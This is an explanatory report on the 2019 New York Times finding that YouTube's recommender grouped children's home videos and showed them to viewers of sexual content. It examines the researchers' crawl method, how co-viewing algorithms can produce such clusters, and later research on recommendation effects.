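# YouTube's Recommendation of Children's Home Videos to Viewers of Sexual Content: The June 2019 New York Times Report

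## What The New York Times reported

On 3 June 2019 The New York Times published *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles*, an investigation by Max Fisher and Amanda Taub that the NZ Herald also ran in syndication. It examined YouTube's recommender, the automated system that chooses which videos or channels to suggest to a viewer next. Fisher and Taub reported that the recommender had gathered home videos of lightly dressed children from across YouTube and was showing them to people who watched sexual content. Many of the videos were ordinary family films, and YouTube had never set out to assemble them for such an audience.

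Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch made the finding while mapping Brazilian YouTube for another purpose. Fisher and Taub placed all three at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, a slight error that doesn't affect the finding. *On YouTube’s Digital Playground*, the centre's short notice of the discovery, lists Kaiser and Córdova as its own and describes Rauchfleisch as working "along with" them. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, an essay from the same month by Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019), gives Rauchfleisch's affiliation as National Taiwan University.

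The article opens with a 10-year-old girl in a suburb of Rio de Janeiro who, with a friend, uploaded a video of the two of them playing in a backyard pool. The girl's mother, whom the Times called Christiane C. to protect the family's privacy, thought nothing of it. A few days later the video had thousands of views, and before long it had 400,000. Christiane watched it again and "got scared by the number of views". According to the researchers, YouTube's recommendation system had begun showing it to users who watched other videos of young, partly clothed children. Christiane learned of this only after the Times alerted a local organisation, which contacted her.

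A view count is the total number of plays that YouTube displays with a video. One person can play a video more than once, so 400,000 views may come from fewer than 400,000 viewers. YouTube's help page *How engagement metrics are counted* describes checks meant to confirm that views come from "actual humans" and to discard others, such as those from one person streaming the same video in several windows. YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August 2026 a view would count from the first frame. The older rule, which survives under the name "engaged view", required a click or some seconds of watching. The 2019 figures predate the change, so they are not inflated by videos that only started to play on a page. View counts do not show who watched a video or how they reached it.

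Viewers who find a child's home video by searching YouTube, following a link from elsewhere or visiting the uploader's channel (the page that holds one uploader's videos) would ordinarily be friends and relatives, but YouTube's suggestions can bring in anyone. YouTube says its recommender compares a viewer's habits with similar habits of other people and uses the comparison to suggest more to watch. Fisher and Taub wrote that such suggestions drive 70 per cent of views. Quartz, reporting a statement by YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, gave 70 per cent as a share of the hours watched, which is a different quantity because one long video can outweigh many short ones. Either way, the figure is an average for the whole site, and the Times article doesn't break down where the 400,000 views of Christiane's daughter's video came from. It is reasonable to infer that the recommender supplied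 most of them, given what the researchers saw it suggesting and the size of the number, but only YouTube had the records to confirm this.

### The comments scandal of February 2019

On 17 February 2019, some months before the Times report, Matt Watson, a former YouTube creator, posted a video accusing the site of facilitating the sexual exploitation of children. Boise State Public Radio's *Advertisers Abandon YouTube Over Concerns That Pedophiles Lurk In Comments Section* (2019), an NPR story, reports Watson's claim that users gathered in the comments on harmless videos of young girls and directed one another to particular moments. Watson said some also traded links to illegal material.

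WIRED, the technology magazine, published its own investigation that week. Its reporters found hundreds of such comments, according to Global News' *YouTube disables comments in response to ‘pedophile problem’*, and many of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views or more. Ads for large brands ran before the videos. Disney, Nestlé and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, pulled their advertising, and AT&T and Hasbro followed.

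KQED's *YouTube Bans Comments On Videos Deemed Vulnerable to Pedophiles Amid Ad Pullback* reports that critics found an older account on which Watson had posted crude videos about picking up women. Watson defended the videos as comedy. Other video makers objected to the call for an advertising boycott because it would cost them income. None of this weakens the central charge about the comments, since WIRED's reporters had also found them and YouTube did not dispute that they were there.

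In CNN's *YouTube takes action as advertisers leave following concerns pedophiles exploited the platform*, a spokesperson said that in 48 hours YouTube had removed thousands of comments and dozens of videos, closed more than 400 channels and reported illegal comments to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It had also disabled comments on tens of millions of videos that included minors. Newcomb (2019) reported in *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments on Videos* that YouTube went further on 28 February. It would now generally remove comments from videos showing minors, except on some channels that actively moderated them and could show a low risk of predatory behaviour. For older minors, it would do so only where it judged a video to be at risk.

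Watson had complained about YouTube's recommendations as well as its comments, calling the site a "wormhole" that offered viewers who entered it more and more videos of the same kind. Tubefilter's *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019) lists the measures of 28 February as the suspension of comments, a new classifier (software that sorts material into categories) to find predatory comments, and stricter enforcement against dangerous stunts. None of these concerned the recommender. YouTube had announced a change to its recommendations in January, but it did not cover children's pool videos. As Newcomb described it, the change concerned misinformation, such as phony miracle cures, and borderline content, YouTube's name for videos that do not break its rules but that it chooses to recommend less.

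Comments are also easier to police than videos because, as Shaban (2019) pointed out in *YouTube axes comments in crackdown on child sexual exploitation*, software can scan text for violations more readily. Turning comments off removes the place where predators could signal to one another, but the video and its viewers remain. The recommender works largely from what people watch, so viewers with a sexual interest in children who could no longer comment on a video still influenced what the system offered others when they watched it. Disabling comments may even have deprived parents and passers-by of the clearest sign of who was watching a video.

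Google knew that the recommender needed attention. At hearings in May 2019, the British public inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA) asked Google's witness about the February reports. According to IICSA's *The Internet Investigation Report*, the witness said the company had turned comments off because its comment classifier "was not working as well as we wanted it to". The witness also said Google was working on the recommender, the "Watch Next" algorithm, to reduce the risk of recommending inappropriate content.

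### The article's claims

According to the article, a user who watched erotic videos might get suggestions for videos of noticeably younger women, then of women posing in children's clothes, and eventually of girls as young as 5 or 6. Users could end up watching videos of children without looking for them. Fisher and Taub connected this with what researchers call the rabbit-hole effect, the claimed tendency of recommendations to lead viewers step by step to more extreme material. YouTube denied that the effect exists.

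Fisher and Taub wrote that a user "might" receive these suggestions and that "some users" might reach the end of the path, but they gave no figure for how many people did. The researchers had collected recommendations with an automated crawl, which can show that a path exists but not that people follow it. In an interview excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids’ videos to pedophiles* (2019), Kaiser said, "The algorithm doesn't force you to click on anything," adding that it creates a context in which going further is easier. The evidence in the article supports this more modest claim, rather than the claim that YouTube turns viewers of adult material into viewers of children.

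Fisher said in a Twitter thread that the girls were no older than 8, but the girl at the centre of the article was 10, so his statement cannot be true of every video. The article's own description is safer to rely on. It describes the children as prepubescent and gives the age of the youngest as 5 or 6.

The claim about grouping is less dramatic than the one about progression but probably more important. Fisher and Taub wrote that each video might be perfectly innocent by itself, but that when the videos are grouped together, "their shared features become unmistakable". YouTube's recommender had gathered dozens of them, mostly from Latin America and Eastern Europe, into what the article describes as a new and easily viewable repository. "It's YouTube's algorithm that connects these channels," Kaiser told the Times.

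This differs from the February scandal, in which people had sought each other out and left pointers, because by June a viewer needed no contact with anyone. The problem is also hard for a moderator to see when reviewing videos one at a time, because no individual video contains anything wrong. YouTube did recognise the danger when a person collected the videos. *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, its reply to the news reports, lists "aggregating videos of minors in potentially exploitative ways" among the company's prohibitions. In the same post, YouTube agreed that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the reports, were innocently posted and broke no rule.

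Not all of the uploads were innocent, though. Fisher and Taub mentioned that fake accounts had apparently uploaded some of the videos. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch noted that some channels seemed to belong to a parent or a child, while others had uploaded videos of several different children. They judged that some of the videos certainly violated YouTube's terms of service. The videos therefore included both family films and material that somebody may have collected on purpose, and no one has published how many there were of each.

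The article treats view counts "sometimes in the millions" as a sign that the system had found an audience for the videos and was holding its attention. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found that on some of the family channels they inspected, most videos had three or four views and one had more than 250,000. The difference they saw was that the child in the popular video wore very little. It is hard to attribute a gap that wide to a family's friends and acquaintances, which suggests that viewers were choosing the video for how little the child wore, something the uploader had not thought about. The view counts don't show how many viewers came through recommendations rather than through a search or a link on another site.

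Fisher and Taub gave inconsistent totals. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in August 2019, they wrote that the recommender had directed "hundreds of thousands of views" to the catalogue, though the video of Christiane's daughter alone had 400,000. Their totals could both be correct if the lower one covers only views that came from recommendations, but neither reporter explained how they had arrived at it. The published figures show only that the audience was large for a home video.

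The Times also reported that some of the videos included links to the children's social media accounts, which strangers could use to write to them. YouTube does not allow children under 13 to have channels and told the Times that it enforces the rule aggressively. Christiane's daughter was 10, and the article does not say whose account she had used.

### What the psychologists said

Fisher and Taub consulted clinicians and researchers about the question of harm. Stephen Blumenthal, a London psychologist who treats people for deviant sexual interests and behaviour, addressed the worry that feeding an interest may also strengthen it. "It's incredibly powerful, and people get drawn into that," he said. The article also reports psychologists' concern that YouTube risked eroding the taboo against paedophilia by placing children beside more mainstream sexual content and displaying high view counts.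 "You normalise it," said Marcus Rogers, a psychologist at Purdue University who has done research on child sexual abuse material. On this account, the view count does some of the damage itself, because it shows a hesitant viewer that many other people have watched the same video.

Rogers also spoke about grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Rogers said that people who actively chat with children online are very adept at drawing them into producing sexualised images or taking part in sexual activity on camera. This is why the links to social media accounts matter. Fisher and Taub also reported that researchers believe most people who look at sexualised imagery go no further.

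These were expert judgements, drawn from clinical work and research on other material. Neither psychologist had measured these videos' effects on viewers, and the article does not report that any child in them was approached or abused as a result. The harm it does document is that a mother in Rio de Janeiro found her daughter on display to hundreds of thousands of strangers and felt that all she could do was forbid the girl to publish on YouTube again.

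## How the researchers found the videos

Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova wanted to know how Brazilian YouTube was organised, which mattered because Brazilians had recently elected several YouTubers to office. They looked for the prominent channels and the communities around them, meaning groups of channels or videos more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network. In their essay about the work, published on 27 June 2019, a little over three weeks after the Times article, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch wrote that their question had changed along the way from how Brazilian YouTube was structured to "How bad is it?"

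### The channel crawl

The team used a crawl, an automated process that starts from chosen pages and follows YouTube's recommendations from one page to the next. They began with 451 channels: political channels, conspiracy-theory channels and the top 250 from Social Blade, a site that ranks channels by audience. Many channel owners suggest other channels on their own pages, and adding those brought the starting list to 1,851.

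From there the crawl followed the "related channels" that YouTube recommended on each channel's page until 2019. It first collected every channel recommended on the 1,851 starting pages, then every channel recommended on the pages of the newly found channels, and so on for five rounds. The resulting map contained 12,341 channels.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had already used much the same method in *How YouTube helps to unite the Right* (2018), where they mapped 13,529 channels in the United States, treating each channel as a point and each recommendation as a line between two points. They admitted that "no one knows what exactly goes into YouTube's channel recommendations", though they assumed that viewing histories and overlapping audiences played a part. Their later Brookings essay, *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*, gives a reason for working with channels. YouTube did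 not personalise channel recommendations, so they stayed fairly stable, whereas video recommendations (the videos suggested beside or after the one being watched) depend on the viewer's habits and change constantly.

The researchers looked closely at perhaps 3,000 of the 12,341 channels, concentrating on the largest communities. Most of what they found was expected, such as politics, mainstream entertainment, conspiracy theories and esoteric beliefs. They also found about 50 sexually suggestive channels, some featuring adult women and others underage girls. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch called the discovery "pure luck". The team left some 9,000 channels unexamined, so the figure of 50 is not an estimate of how many such channels were in the map or on YouTube as a whole.

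### From channels to videos

The researchers next took the most-viewed videos that these channels had posted since January 2018. They collected the top 20 recommendations for each video through YouTube's API, which lets outside software request data from the site. They then combined the results by channel, so that a recommendation from any video on one channel to any video on another counted as a link between the two channels. They ran community detection on this network to find groups of closely linked channels.

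Community detection sorts a network into groups using only its links. *Modularity and community structure in networks* describes these groups as densely connected inside, with only sparser connections between them. Suppose channels A, B and C all link to one another, channels D, E and F do the same, and a single link joins C to D. Dividing the channels into ABC and DEF keeps six of the seven links, or 86 per cent, inside a group. If the links were placed at random, with each channel keeping its number of links, only 50 per cent would be expected to fall inside those groups. The difference, 0.36, is the division's modularity. Moving C into the group with D, E and F lowers the modularity to 0.12, so C stays with A and B.

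The calculation does not take into account what the channels show, so a person has to look at A, B and C to find out that they are all, say, cooking channels. The essay does not name the team's algorithm, but for their American map they used Louvain, a common algorithm that moves points from group to group for as long as doing so raises the modularity.

*Understanding complexity via network theory* (2020) notes that some algorithms for finding communities overlook real ones or lump together points that do not belong together. *When are networks truly modular?* explains that even a completely random network can be divided into groups with a modularity above zero. A community on a map is therefore weak evidence until somebody has examined its contents or compared the network with a random one. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch made that comparison for their American and German channel maps and reported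 in the Brookings essay that YouTube's recommendations differed significantly from chance. They reported no such test for the Brazilian videos.

The researchers described three communities of channels. One consisted of channels that showed adults in sexually suggestive but not explicit situations, sometimes with advertisements. Another was harder to characterise. It included channels that seemed to belong to teenagers, as well as an adult woman who used YouTube to send viewers to her pages on other sites. The last consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children. Such channels are unlikely to have been grouped this way by chance, though the researchers watched only a few of the videos.

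The lopsided view counts on the family channels also support the finding, and they come from YouTube's own counter rather than the network analysis. In an interview for CBS News' *YouTube's Algorithm Keeps Suggesting Home Videos Of Kids To Pedophiles*, Kaiser said that the outliers often had 250,000 views or more, while the same uploader's other videos had a few dozen, not the three or four mentioned in the essay. Even with this higher baseline, an outlier had thousands of times as many views as the uploader's other videos.

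### How far away the videos were

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch also counted how many recommendations separated the other channels in the map from the sexually suggestive ones. More than half of the other channels eventually led to the suggestive ones through a chain of recommendations, but most of these chains were more than ten steps long.

A crawl of five rounds can produce distances above ten because it guarantees only that every channel lies within five steps of at least one starting channel. The route from any other channel can be much longer. Some distances may also be too long because, if the team did not collect the recommendations on the channels it added last, those channels would look like dead ends. The distances also cover only the route to the sexually suggestive channels. A viewer would need at least one more step, through a video recommendation, to reach the community of small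 children's videos.

A viewer of football or political commentary would have had to pick the right recommendation more than ten times in a row to reach the children's videos, while a viewer of the suggestive channels was already close. The path described in the Times article seems much shorter because it starts from sexual videos. The finding is therefore mainly about people who were watching sexual content, and it gives little reason to think that YouTube was steering its general audience towards the children's videos.

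The two descriptions of the method don't clearly match. According to the technology site Gizmodo, the Times article described a server that followed YouTube's recommendations thousands of times and built a map from the results, which sounds like a long series of moves from video to video. The researchers' essay describes five rounds of channel recommendations followed by one round of video recommendations. The team may have run other crawls that the essay doesn't mention.

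If there was only one round, the children's channels were even closer to the suggestive channels than the article implies. Every channel that the video stage added would have been one click from a popular video on a suggestive channel, if the viewer looked through all 20 suggestions. The article's account of a gradual shift to younger and younger people would then describe the whole network rather than any one viewer's path through it.

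Combining videos by channel can also create paths that a viewer might not be able to follow. If a video on channel A leads to a cookery video on channel B, and a different video on channel B leads to channel C, the combined network shows a path from A to C. But a person who clicks through to the cookery video will not necessarily see a suggestion for C. The channel network is good evidence of which channels the recommender associated with one another, but weaker evidence of the exact route a viewer would take.

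### What the crawl could not record

The team discussed the limits of this kind of work more fully in *Fighting Zika With Honey* (Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova, 2021), a study of health misinformation. They searched Brazilian YouTube for the Zika virus, took the top 450 results and followed the recommendations for two rounds, which gave them 20,509 videos. They collected only the top 10 recommendations for each video, half as many as in 2019, because they thought users were unlikely to scroll through the full list.

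The researchers did all this without logging in, and acknowledged that the lack of personalisation was a limitation. Once a user logs in with personalisation turned on, their own history affects the suggestions. The team collected "platform-level recommendations", a general baseline that probably applies to everyone. They took the idea from *Tubes & Bubbles* (Roth, Mazières and Menezes, 2020), which describes such networks as the background to the routes that users might take. *How over is it?* (2020), a study of misogynist videos on YouTube, likewise notes that recommendations from the API resemble those a logged-out viewer would see.

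The same caveat matters more for the children's videos, because the people of most concern have a history of watching such material and the crawl had no viewing history. A logged-in viewer with that history may well have received more suggestions of children's videos than the crawl recorded, but this is an inference, and nobody outside YouTube could observe those suggestions on a large scale. Fisher and Taub were too confident when they said, while answering questions on Reddit, that the algorithm's inputs and outputs "all happen in public view". The public could see the videos and the logged-out suggestions, but not individual viewing histories or the suggestions based on them.

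The crawl also did not record who watched the videos or how many people followed the path. A path can exist even if very few viewers follow it. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), simulated viewers started from "alt-lite" political channels and clicked on channel recommendations at random. They came across a channel of the more extreme "alt-right" within five steps in only about 4 per cent of cases. Kaiser's team published no such calculation for the children's videos. The Brookings essay points out that only channel owners can see how much of their traffic comes from recommendations. Christiane's family, for example, could in principle have looked this up for the pool video.

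The design is least informative about whether viewers' interests changed. To find that out, researchers would have to follow real viewers over time and compare them with similar viewers who did not get the recommendations. Some descriptions of the finding go beyond the evidence. The Berkman Klein Center announced that the algorithm "drives engagement" with content that enables child sexual exploitation, although the crawl did not measure engagement. On Reddit, Fisher and Taub claimed that YouTube's algorithm "created this audience". Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had been more careful in their 2018 writing on far-right channels, where they said that YouTube's algorithms "are not creating something that is not already there". In their view, the channels and their overlapping audiences already existed, and the recommender visibly connected them.

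The Zika study also shows why it is risky to infer a motive from a community of videos. Kaiser and colleagues found that the recommender had linked videos about the virus to an old Yugoslavian television series called *Žikina dinastija*, apparently because of the name. They found no separate community of misinformation, because false claims about Zika were mixed in with accurate videos. The method therefore does not always find a troubling community when researchers look for one, which makes the community of children's videos somewhat more convincing. But this does not explain why the recommender put those videos together.

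### Why the finding went to a newspaper

The researchers first had to decide whether to continue, because anyone who collects data about possible child sexual exploitation, even by accident, runs a legal risk. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch took advice from the cyberlaw clinic at the Berkman Klein Center and from the Times's lawyers, and together they agreed on a limited research plan. As part of that plan, the team reported the channels they had identified to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They judged that most, if not all, of the videos they had watched did not break US law. The legal limits probably also help explain why they watched so few.

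The researchers decided against a journal article mainly because peer review would have delayed publication by about a year, even if everything went well. They thought it "highly irresponsible" to leave the children and their families waiting that long for YouTube to act. They could have posted a working paper sooner, but they said their field gives such papers less weight.

They also did not want anyone to repeat the study. Scientists normally publish their methods so that others can check them, but a full description would have shown people how to find the videos. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch published the outline of their method only after YouTube had made the crawl impossible to reproduce by removing channel recommendations.

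These were good reasons, but readers can check little of the work. The team understandably did not release a list of channels. It also published none of the totals that would have been safe to share, such as the number of channels in the children's community or the share of recommendations that led to it. The essay is imprecise in places. For example, it refers to four core communities and then lists five kinds of channel. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch say that the Times reporters questioned and validated their findings. That is a real check, but reporters do not usually test a network analysis the way a specialist reviewer would.

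Nobody can now make up for this by rerunning the study. Channel recommendations are no longer available, and on 7 August 2023 Google ended support for the API option that returned videos related to a given video, which the team probably used for the second half of their work.

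## How a recommender can group innocent videos for a sexual audience

YouTube has never publicly explained why its recommender linked children's home videos to one another and to sexual content. Fisher and Taub wrote, in an article run by the NZ Herald, that the company does not reveal how the system selects videos. Google's engineers have described several versions of the recommender in research papers, but the papers do not discuss these videos. Any account of the cause is therefore an inference from how such systems work.

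### Co-viewing

Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, described a version that relied on co-viewing, treating two videos as related if the same people watched both. For each pair of videos, the system counted how often people watched both in one session, usually a period of 24 hours. A raw count would make a hit song look related to almost everything, so the engineers divided it by a measure of the two videos' popularity. The simplest measure they gave was the product of the two videos' total views:

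score = times people watched both videos ÷ (total views of the first × total views of the second)

The highest-scoring videos became candidates for recommendation, provided that they passed a minimum score.

As an invented example of how this formula works, suppose a family's home video has 200 views, each from a different person. Fifty of the viewers seek out videos of lightly dressed children, and the other 150 are friends, relatives and people who came across it by chance. Some of the 200 have also watched a second video by the same family, a similar video by a family they don't know, or a popular music video.

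| Other video | Its total views | Viewers it shares with the home video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second clip by the same family | 40 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| Similar video by another family | 300 | 30 | 0.0005 |
| Music video | 1,000,000 | 40 | 0.0000002 |

The other family's video scores 2,500 times higher than the music video, even though it shares fewer viewers with the home video. If its 30 shared viewers all come from the 50 who seek out such videos, a quarter of the home video's audience has decided which stranger's video appears beside it. The remaining 150 people have little influence because their tastes are scattered. Any video that many of them watched is probably popular, and the formula discounts popular videos. The family's own clips score highest, but there are only so many of them, and the similar videos come next.

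The recommendations then change the audience. If they bring 1,000 more viewers who seek out such videos, that group grows from 50 of 200 viewers to 1,050 of 1,200, or from 25 to 87.5 per cent. Suppose all 1,000 newcomers watch both families' videos and none watches the music video. The score between the two home videos rises to about 0.00066, while the music video's score falls. The home videos' score was 2,500 times the music video's and is now nearly 20,000 times as high, so the system will recommend the two home videos together even more readily.

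The formula has no term for children, clothing or sex. It groups any videos whose viewers share an unusual taste, and would group videos of model railways in the same way.

A video with three or four views shares too few viewers with any other video for a co-viewing score to be reliable. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a 2016 Google demonstration by Lee, presented a model trained to predict which videos people would watch one after another, using only what the videos looked like. Such a model could place a newly uploaded video beside others before anyone had watched it. It is unknown whether YouTube used anything similar on the children's videos, which may instead have reached their first unwanted viewers through search.

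### What later systems learned to predict

YouTube had moved well beyond the 2010 formula before the Times report. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a system with two neural networks. The first cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates. Engineers trained it to predict which video a person would watch next, based on what that person had already watched. The second ranked the candidates, mainly by how long the person was expected to watch each one.

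The first network represented every viewer and every video as a list of numbers and looked for videos whose numbers matched the viewer's. The effect was similar to calculating a co-viewing score for each pair of videos, without the need to calculate one. If people with similar histories tend to watch two videos, training gives those videos similar numbers. This can produce a cluster of children's videos even though the network has no label for what the cluster contains.

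*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), presented that September, describes the published design closest in time to the Times report. The system drew candidate videos from several sources. One source matched the topic of the video on screen, and another used how often people had watched two videos together, so explicit co-viewing was still in use. A neural network then predicted whether the viewer would click on each candidate, how long they would watch, and whether they would like or dismiss it. The system combined these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers set by hand.

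Likes and dismissals were included because a click is poor evidence that someone enjoyed a video. YouTube also lists subscriptions and satisfaction surveys among the signals it uses. These signals help against misleading titles, which attract clicks but disappoint viewers. They don't address this problem, because a viewer who wanted to see lightly dressed children and was shown them would be satisfied.

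Kumthekar and colleagues knew that their system's rankings could bias the data it learned from. People often click on a video because it is at the top of the list, and a model trained on those clicks then learns to put it at the top again. The engineers added a small separate network to estimate how much the video's position contributed to each click. This corrects for feedback caused by position, but not for the feedback in the invented example, where the new viewers wanted the video and would have clicked on it even if it had been lower on the list.

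The newest designs also use co-viewing. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, based on Google's large language model Gemini, that now supplies candidates for YouTube's recommendations. The system gives every video a short series of codes that summarise its text, images and sound. Engineers train the coding model to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together and different codes to other videos. The language model then uses the codes of the videos a person has watched to generate codes for the one they are likely to click on next.

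In one test, the system's top ten predictions included the video a person went on to choose 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent without the co-viewing part of the training. He and colleagues also found that the new system spread its recommendations over many more videos. With the new system, 95 per cent of the recommendations shown were spread over 2.6 times as many different long videos as with the older model, and 13 times as many short ones. This helps little-known musicians find an audience, but it may be unwelcome to families who never wanted one.

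Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, reported that YouTube also uses such codes to rank videos on its home page and beside the video being watched. The codes give the ranking model information about a video's content even before anyone has interacted with it, and the engineers found that rarely watched videos benefited disproportionately. In 2019 a home video probably needed some viewers with a sexual interest in children before co-viewing could place it among similar videos. A newer system could in principle place it there on the day of upload, because it resembles videos that those viewers already watch. Whether this happens depends on YouTube's separate limits on recommending videos of children, which the engineers' papers do not discuss.

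Google has tried to make the recommender less repetitive, but not in a way that would break up such a group. According to *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people give higher ratings to what they already know, so the system predicts higher ratings for it and keeps recommending it. The paper's correction, now in use on YouTube, divides each predicted rating by the average for equally familiar videos. If a familiar channel has a predicted rating of 4.5 where 4.5 is typical, and an unfamiliar one has 4.0 where 3.2 is typical, their corrected scores are 1.0 and 1.25, so the unfamiliar channel moves ahead. For somebody who watches children's home videos, the unfamiliar channel could easily be another family's.

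### Why checking each video misses the problem

Software that checks videos one at a time will miss the problem, as a moderator does, because the video itself usually breaks no rule. In the invented example, the video stays the same as the share of its viewers with a sexual interest in it grows from a quarter to seven-eighths. The audience and the surrounding videos change, but a moderator can't see either by watching the video.

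YouTube says it employs external evaluators to help it judge how "an average viewer" might see a video. This is a sensible way to assess a misleading health video, which is dangerous because ordinary people may believe it. It works badly for a child's home video, because an average viewer sees a family at play, while the danger comes from viewers with a sexual interest in children.

To detect this grouping, YouTube would have to look at a video's audience. It could check whether one clip had thousands of times as many views as the uploader's others, or whether most of its viewers had come from sexual content. YouTube already keeps the records needed for both checks, but both would produce false positives. A clip can become popular because it is funny, and an adult who has watched something erotic may also watch a niece's swimming race. Judging viewers by their histories would also require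 the company to guess at their sexual interests, and wrong guesses would have serious consequences for the people involved.

Checking videos one at a time is more useful for identifying which ones show children. Software can do that fairly well, and YouTube could then recommend those videos more cautiously without working out who was watching them or why.

### Serving an interest or creating one

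The Times article claimed both that the recommender found children's videos for people who already had a sexual interest in children, and that it led people without that interest towards those videos. Co-viewing explains the first claim whether or not the second is true, because the 50 viewers in the invented example had their interest before the system recommended anything. Fisher and Taub wrote in the NZ Herald version that the algorithm learned in part from users who had sought out revealing images of children.

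Co-viewing can also put children's videos in front of people who never wanted them. If enough viewers of an adult sexual video also watch a child's home video, the system links the two and may suggest the home video to everyone who watches the adult one, though most of them may ignore it. Neither the crawl nor this explanation can show how many people click.

YouTube denied that there was a rabbit-hole effect. Jennifer O'Connor, its product director for trust and safety, told the Times it was not clear that the recommender "takes you in one direction or another", although she said the company wanted to be more conservative where children were concerned. That March, Neal Mohan had defended the system in a Times interview about political extremism by saying it did not use extremism as a signal. This defence is weak, because the co-viewing formula can sort videos by children's clothing without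 using clothing as a signal.

In the Berkman Klein Center excerpt, Kaiser said that the algorithm doesn't force anyone to click, which was closer to YouTube's position than the headlines suggested. His remark is consistent with his view that recommendations make going further easier, since they can lead people to watch more without forcing them to.

Researchers have since studied the rabbit-hole effect at length, mostly in politics. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) screened 1,187 studies and kept 23 that examined whether YouTube's recommender led to problematic content. Fourteen found that it did, seven had mixed results and two found that it did not. Nine concerned extremist or radicalising videos, and four concerned content unsafe for children. Only four of the 23 accounted for personalisation.

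The count of 14 to two does not distinguish between the two claims, because Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted recommendations from harmless videos to problematic ones and also from one problematic video to another. One would expect the second kind from a system that simply gives people more of what they are watching.

Later studies tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. One method uses sock puppets, automated accounts that watch chosen videos to build up a history and then record what YouTube suggests. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* had simulated viewers with no history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that accounts with a history are better, because they set off the same feedback that real users experience, while any drift in what they see must come from the recommender. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial,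 extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports a small but real drift toward the extremes as such accounts followed recommendations. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts trained on very left-wing videos and from +0.77 to +0.79 for those trained on very right-wing ones.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) objected in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that such audits lack a comparison. An account that follows recommendations may end up watching extreme videos, but a real person with the same history might have chosen even more extreme ones without them. To provide a comparison, they took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same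 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Of the other three, one picked the top suggestion beside each video, one picked a random suggestion from beside it, and one picked a random video from the home page.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material, so for them the recommender was, if anything, a moderating influence. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from beside the videos within about 30 views but lasted longer on the home page.

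In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a separate question, whether recommendations change people's opinions. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with political recommendations that the researchers had made more balanced or more slanted. The changes had little effect on participants' views about policy. The experiments were short, so they cannot rule out an effect that builds up over months.

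These studies make it harder to believe that YouTube routinely turns moderate people into extremists. They provide less evidence about the children's videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used histories from October 2021 to December 2022, and they noted that YouTube had substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so their results cannot show how the system behaved before those changes.

The audience is also much harder to study. Far-right viewing made up only 1.12 per cent of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled, and they had to select far-right viewers deliberately to have enough of them. Viewers with a sexual interest in children are probably rarer still, and a history of family videos does not reliably identify them. A recommender can make viewing more moderate on average and still serve a small group very efficiently. Researchers also could not ethically run an experiment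 like Liu's by showing people sexualised groupings of children's videos to see whether their interests changed.

One result that carries over fairly well is that the suggestions beside a video adapted quickly when the bots changed what they watched. The suggestions therefore depended heavily on recent viewing, not only on a long history. This fits what Kaiser's team saw in 2019, when a crawl with no viewing history still found the children's channels grouped together. It also suggests that a person would not need a long history of watching such videos before YouTube offered more of them.

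The political research also matters less because a recommender can harm a child in a home video without changing any viewer's interests. Showing the video to thousands of people who already have a sexual interest in children harms the child's privacy and may put the child at risk of contact from them. With extremist videos, the main worry was that the recommender would convert people, so it does limited damage if it shows them only to people who are already extremists.

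## What YouTube changed and what it refused to change

Before the Times article appeared, Fisher and Taub told YouTube what the researchers had found. The company removed several of the videos but left many others up. The recommender also stopped linking some of the remaining videos to one another. YouTube told the reporters that the change in links probably came from routine tuning, not a change of policy. If so, later tuning could have restored them.

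Kaiser and Rauchfleisch wrote that YouTube also dropped channel recommendations while the Times was asking for comment, on the grounds that they "weren't frequently used". That may well be true, and the timing alone doesn't show otherwise. The change closed one route to the sexually suggestive channels but left in place the video recommendations that had led the researchers to the children's videos. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch commended YouTube for removing some of the material and adjusting its algorithms, but noted, more than three weeks after the article, that they had heard nothing from the company about their research.

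YouTube published a blog post about protecting minors on 3 June, the same day as the article. The company said it had extended its limits on recommending borderline content to "videos featuring minors in risky situations" and had already applied them to tens of millions of videos. It said the children in these videos could be at risk of exploitation online or offline.

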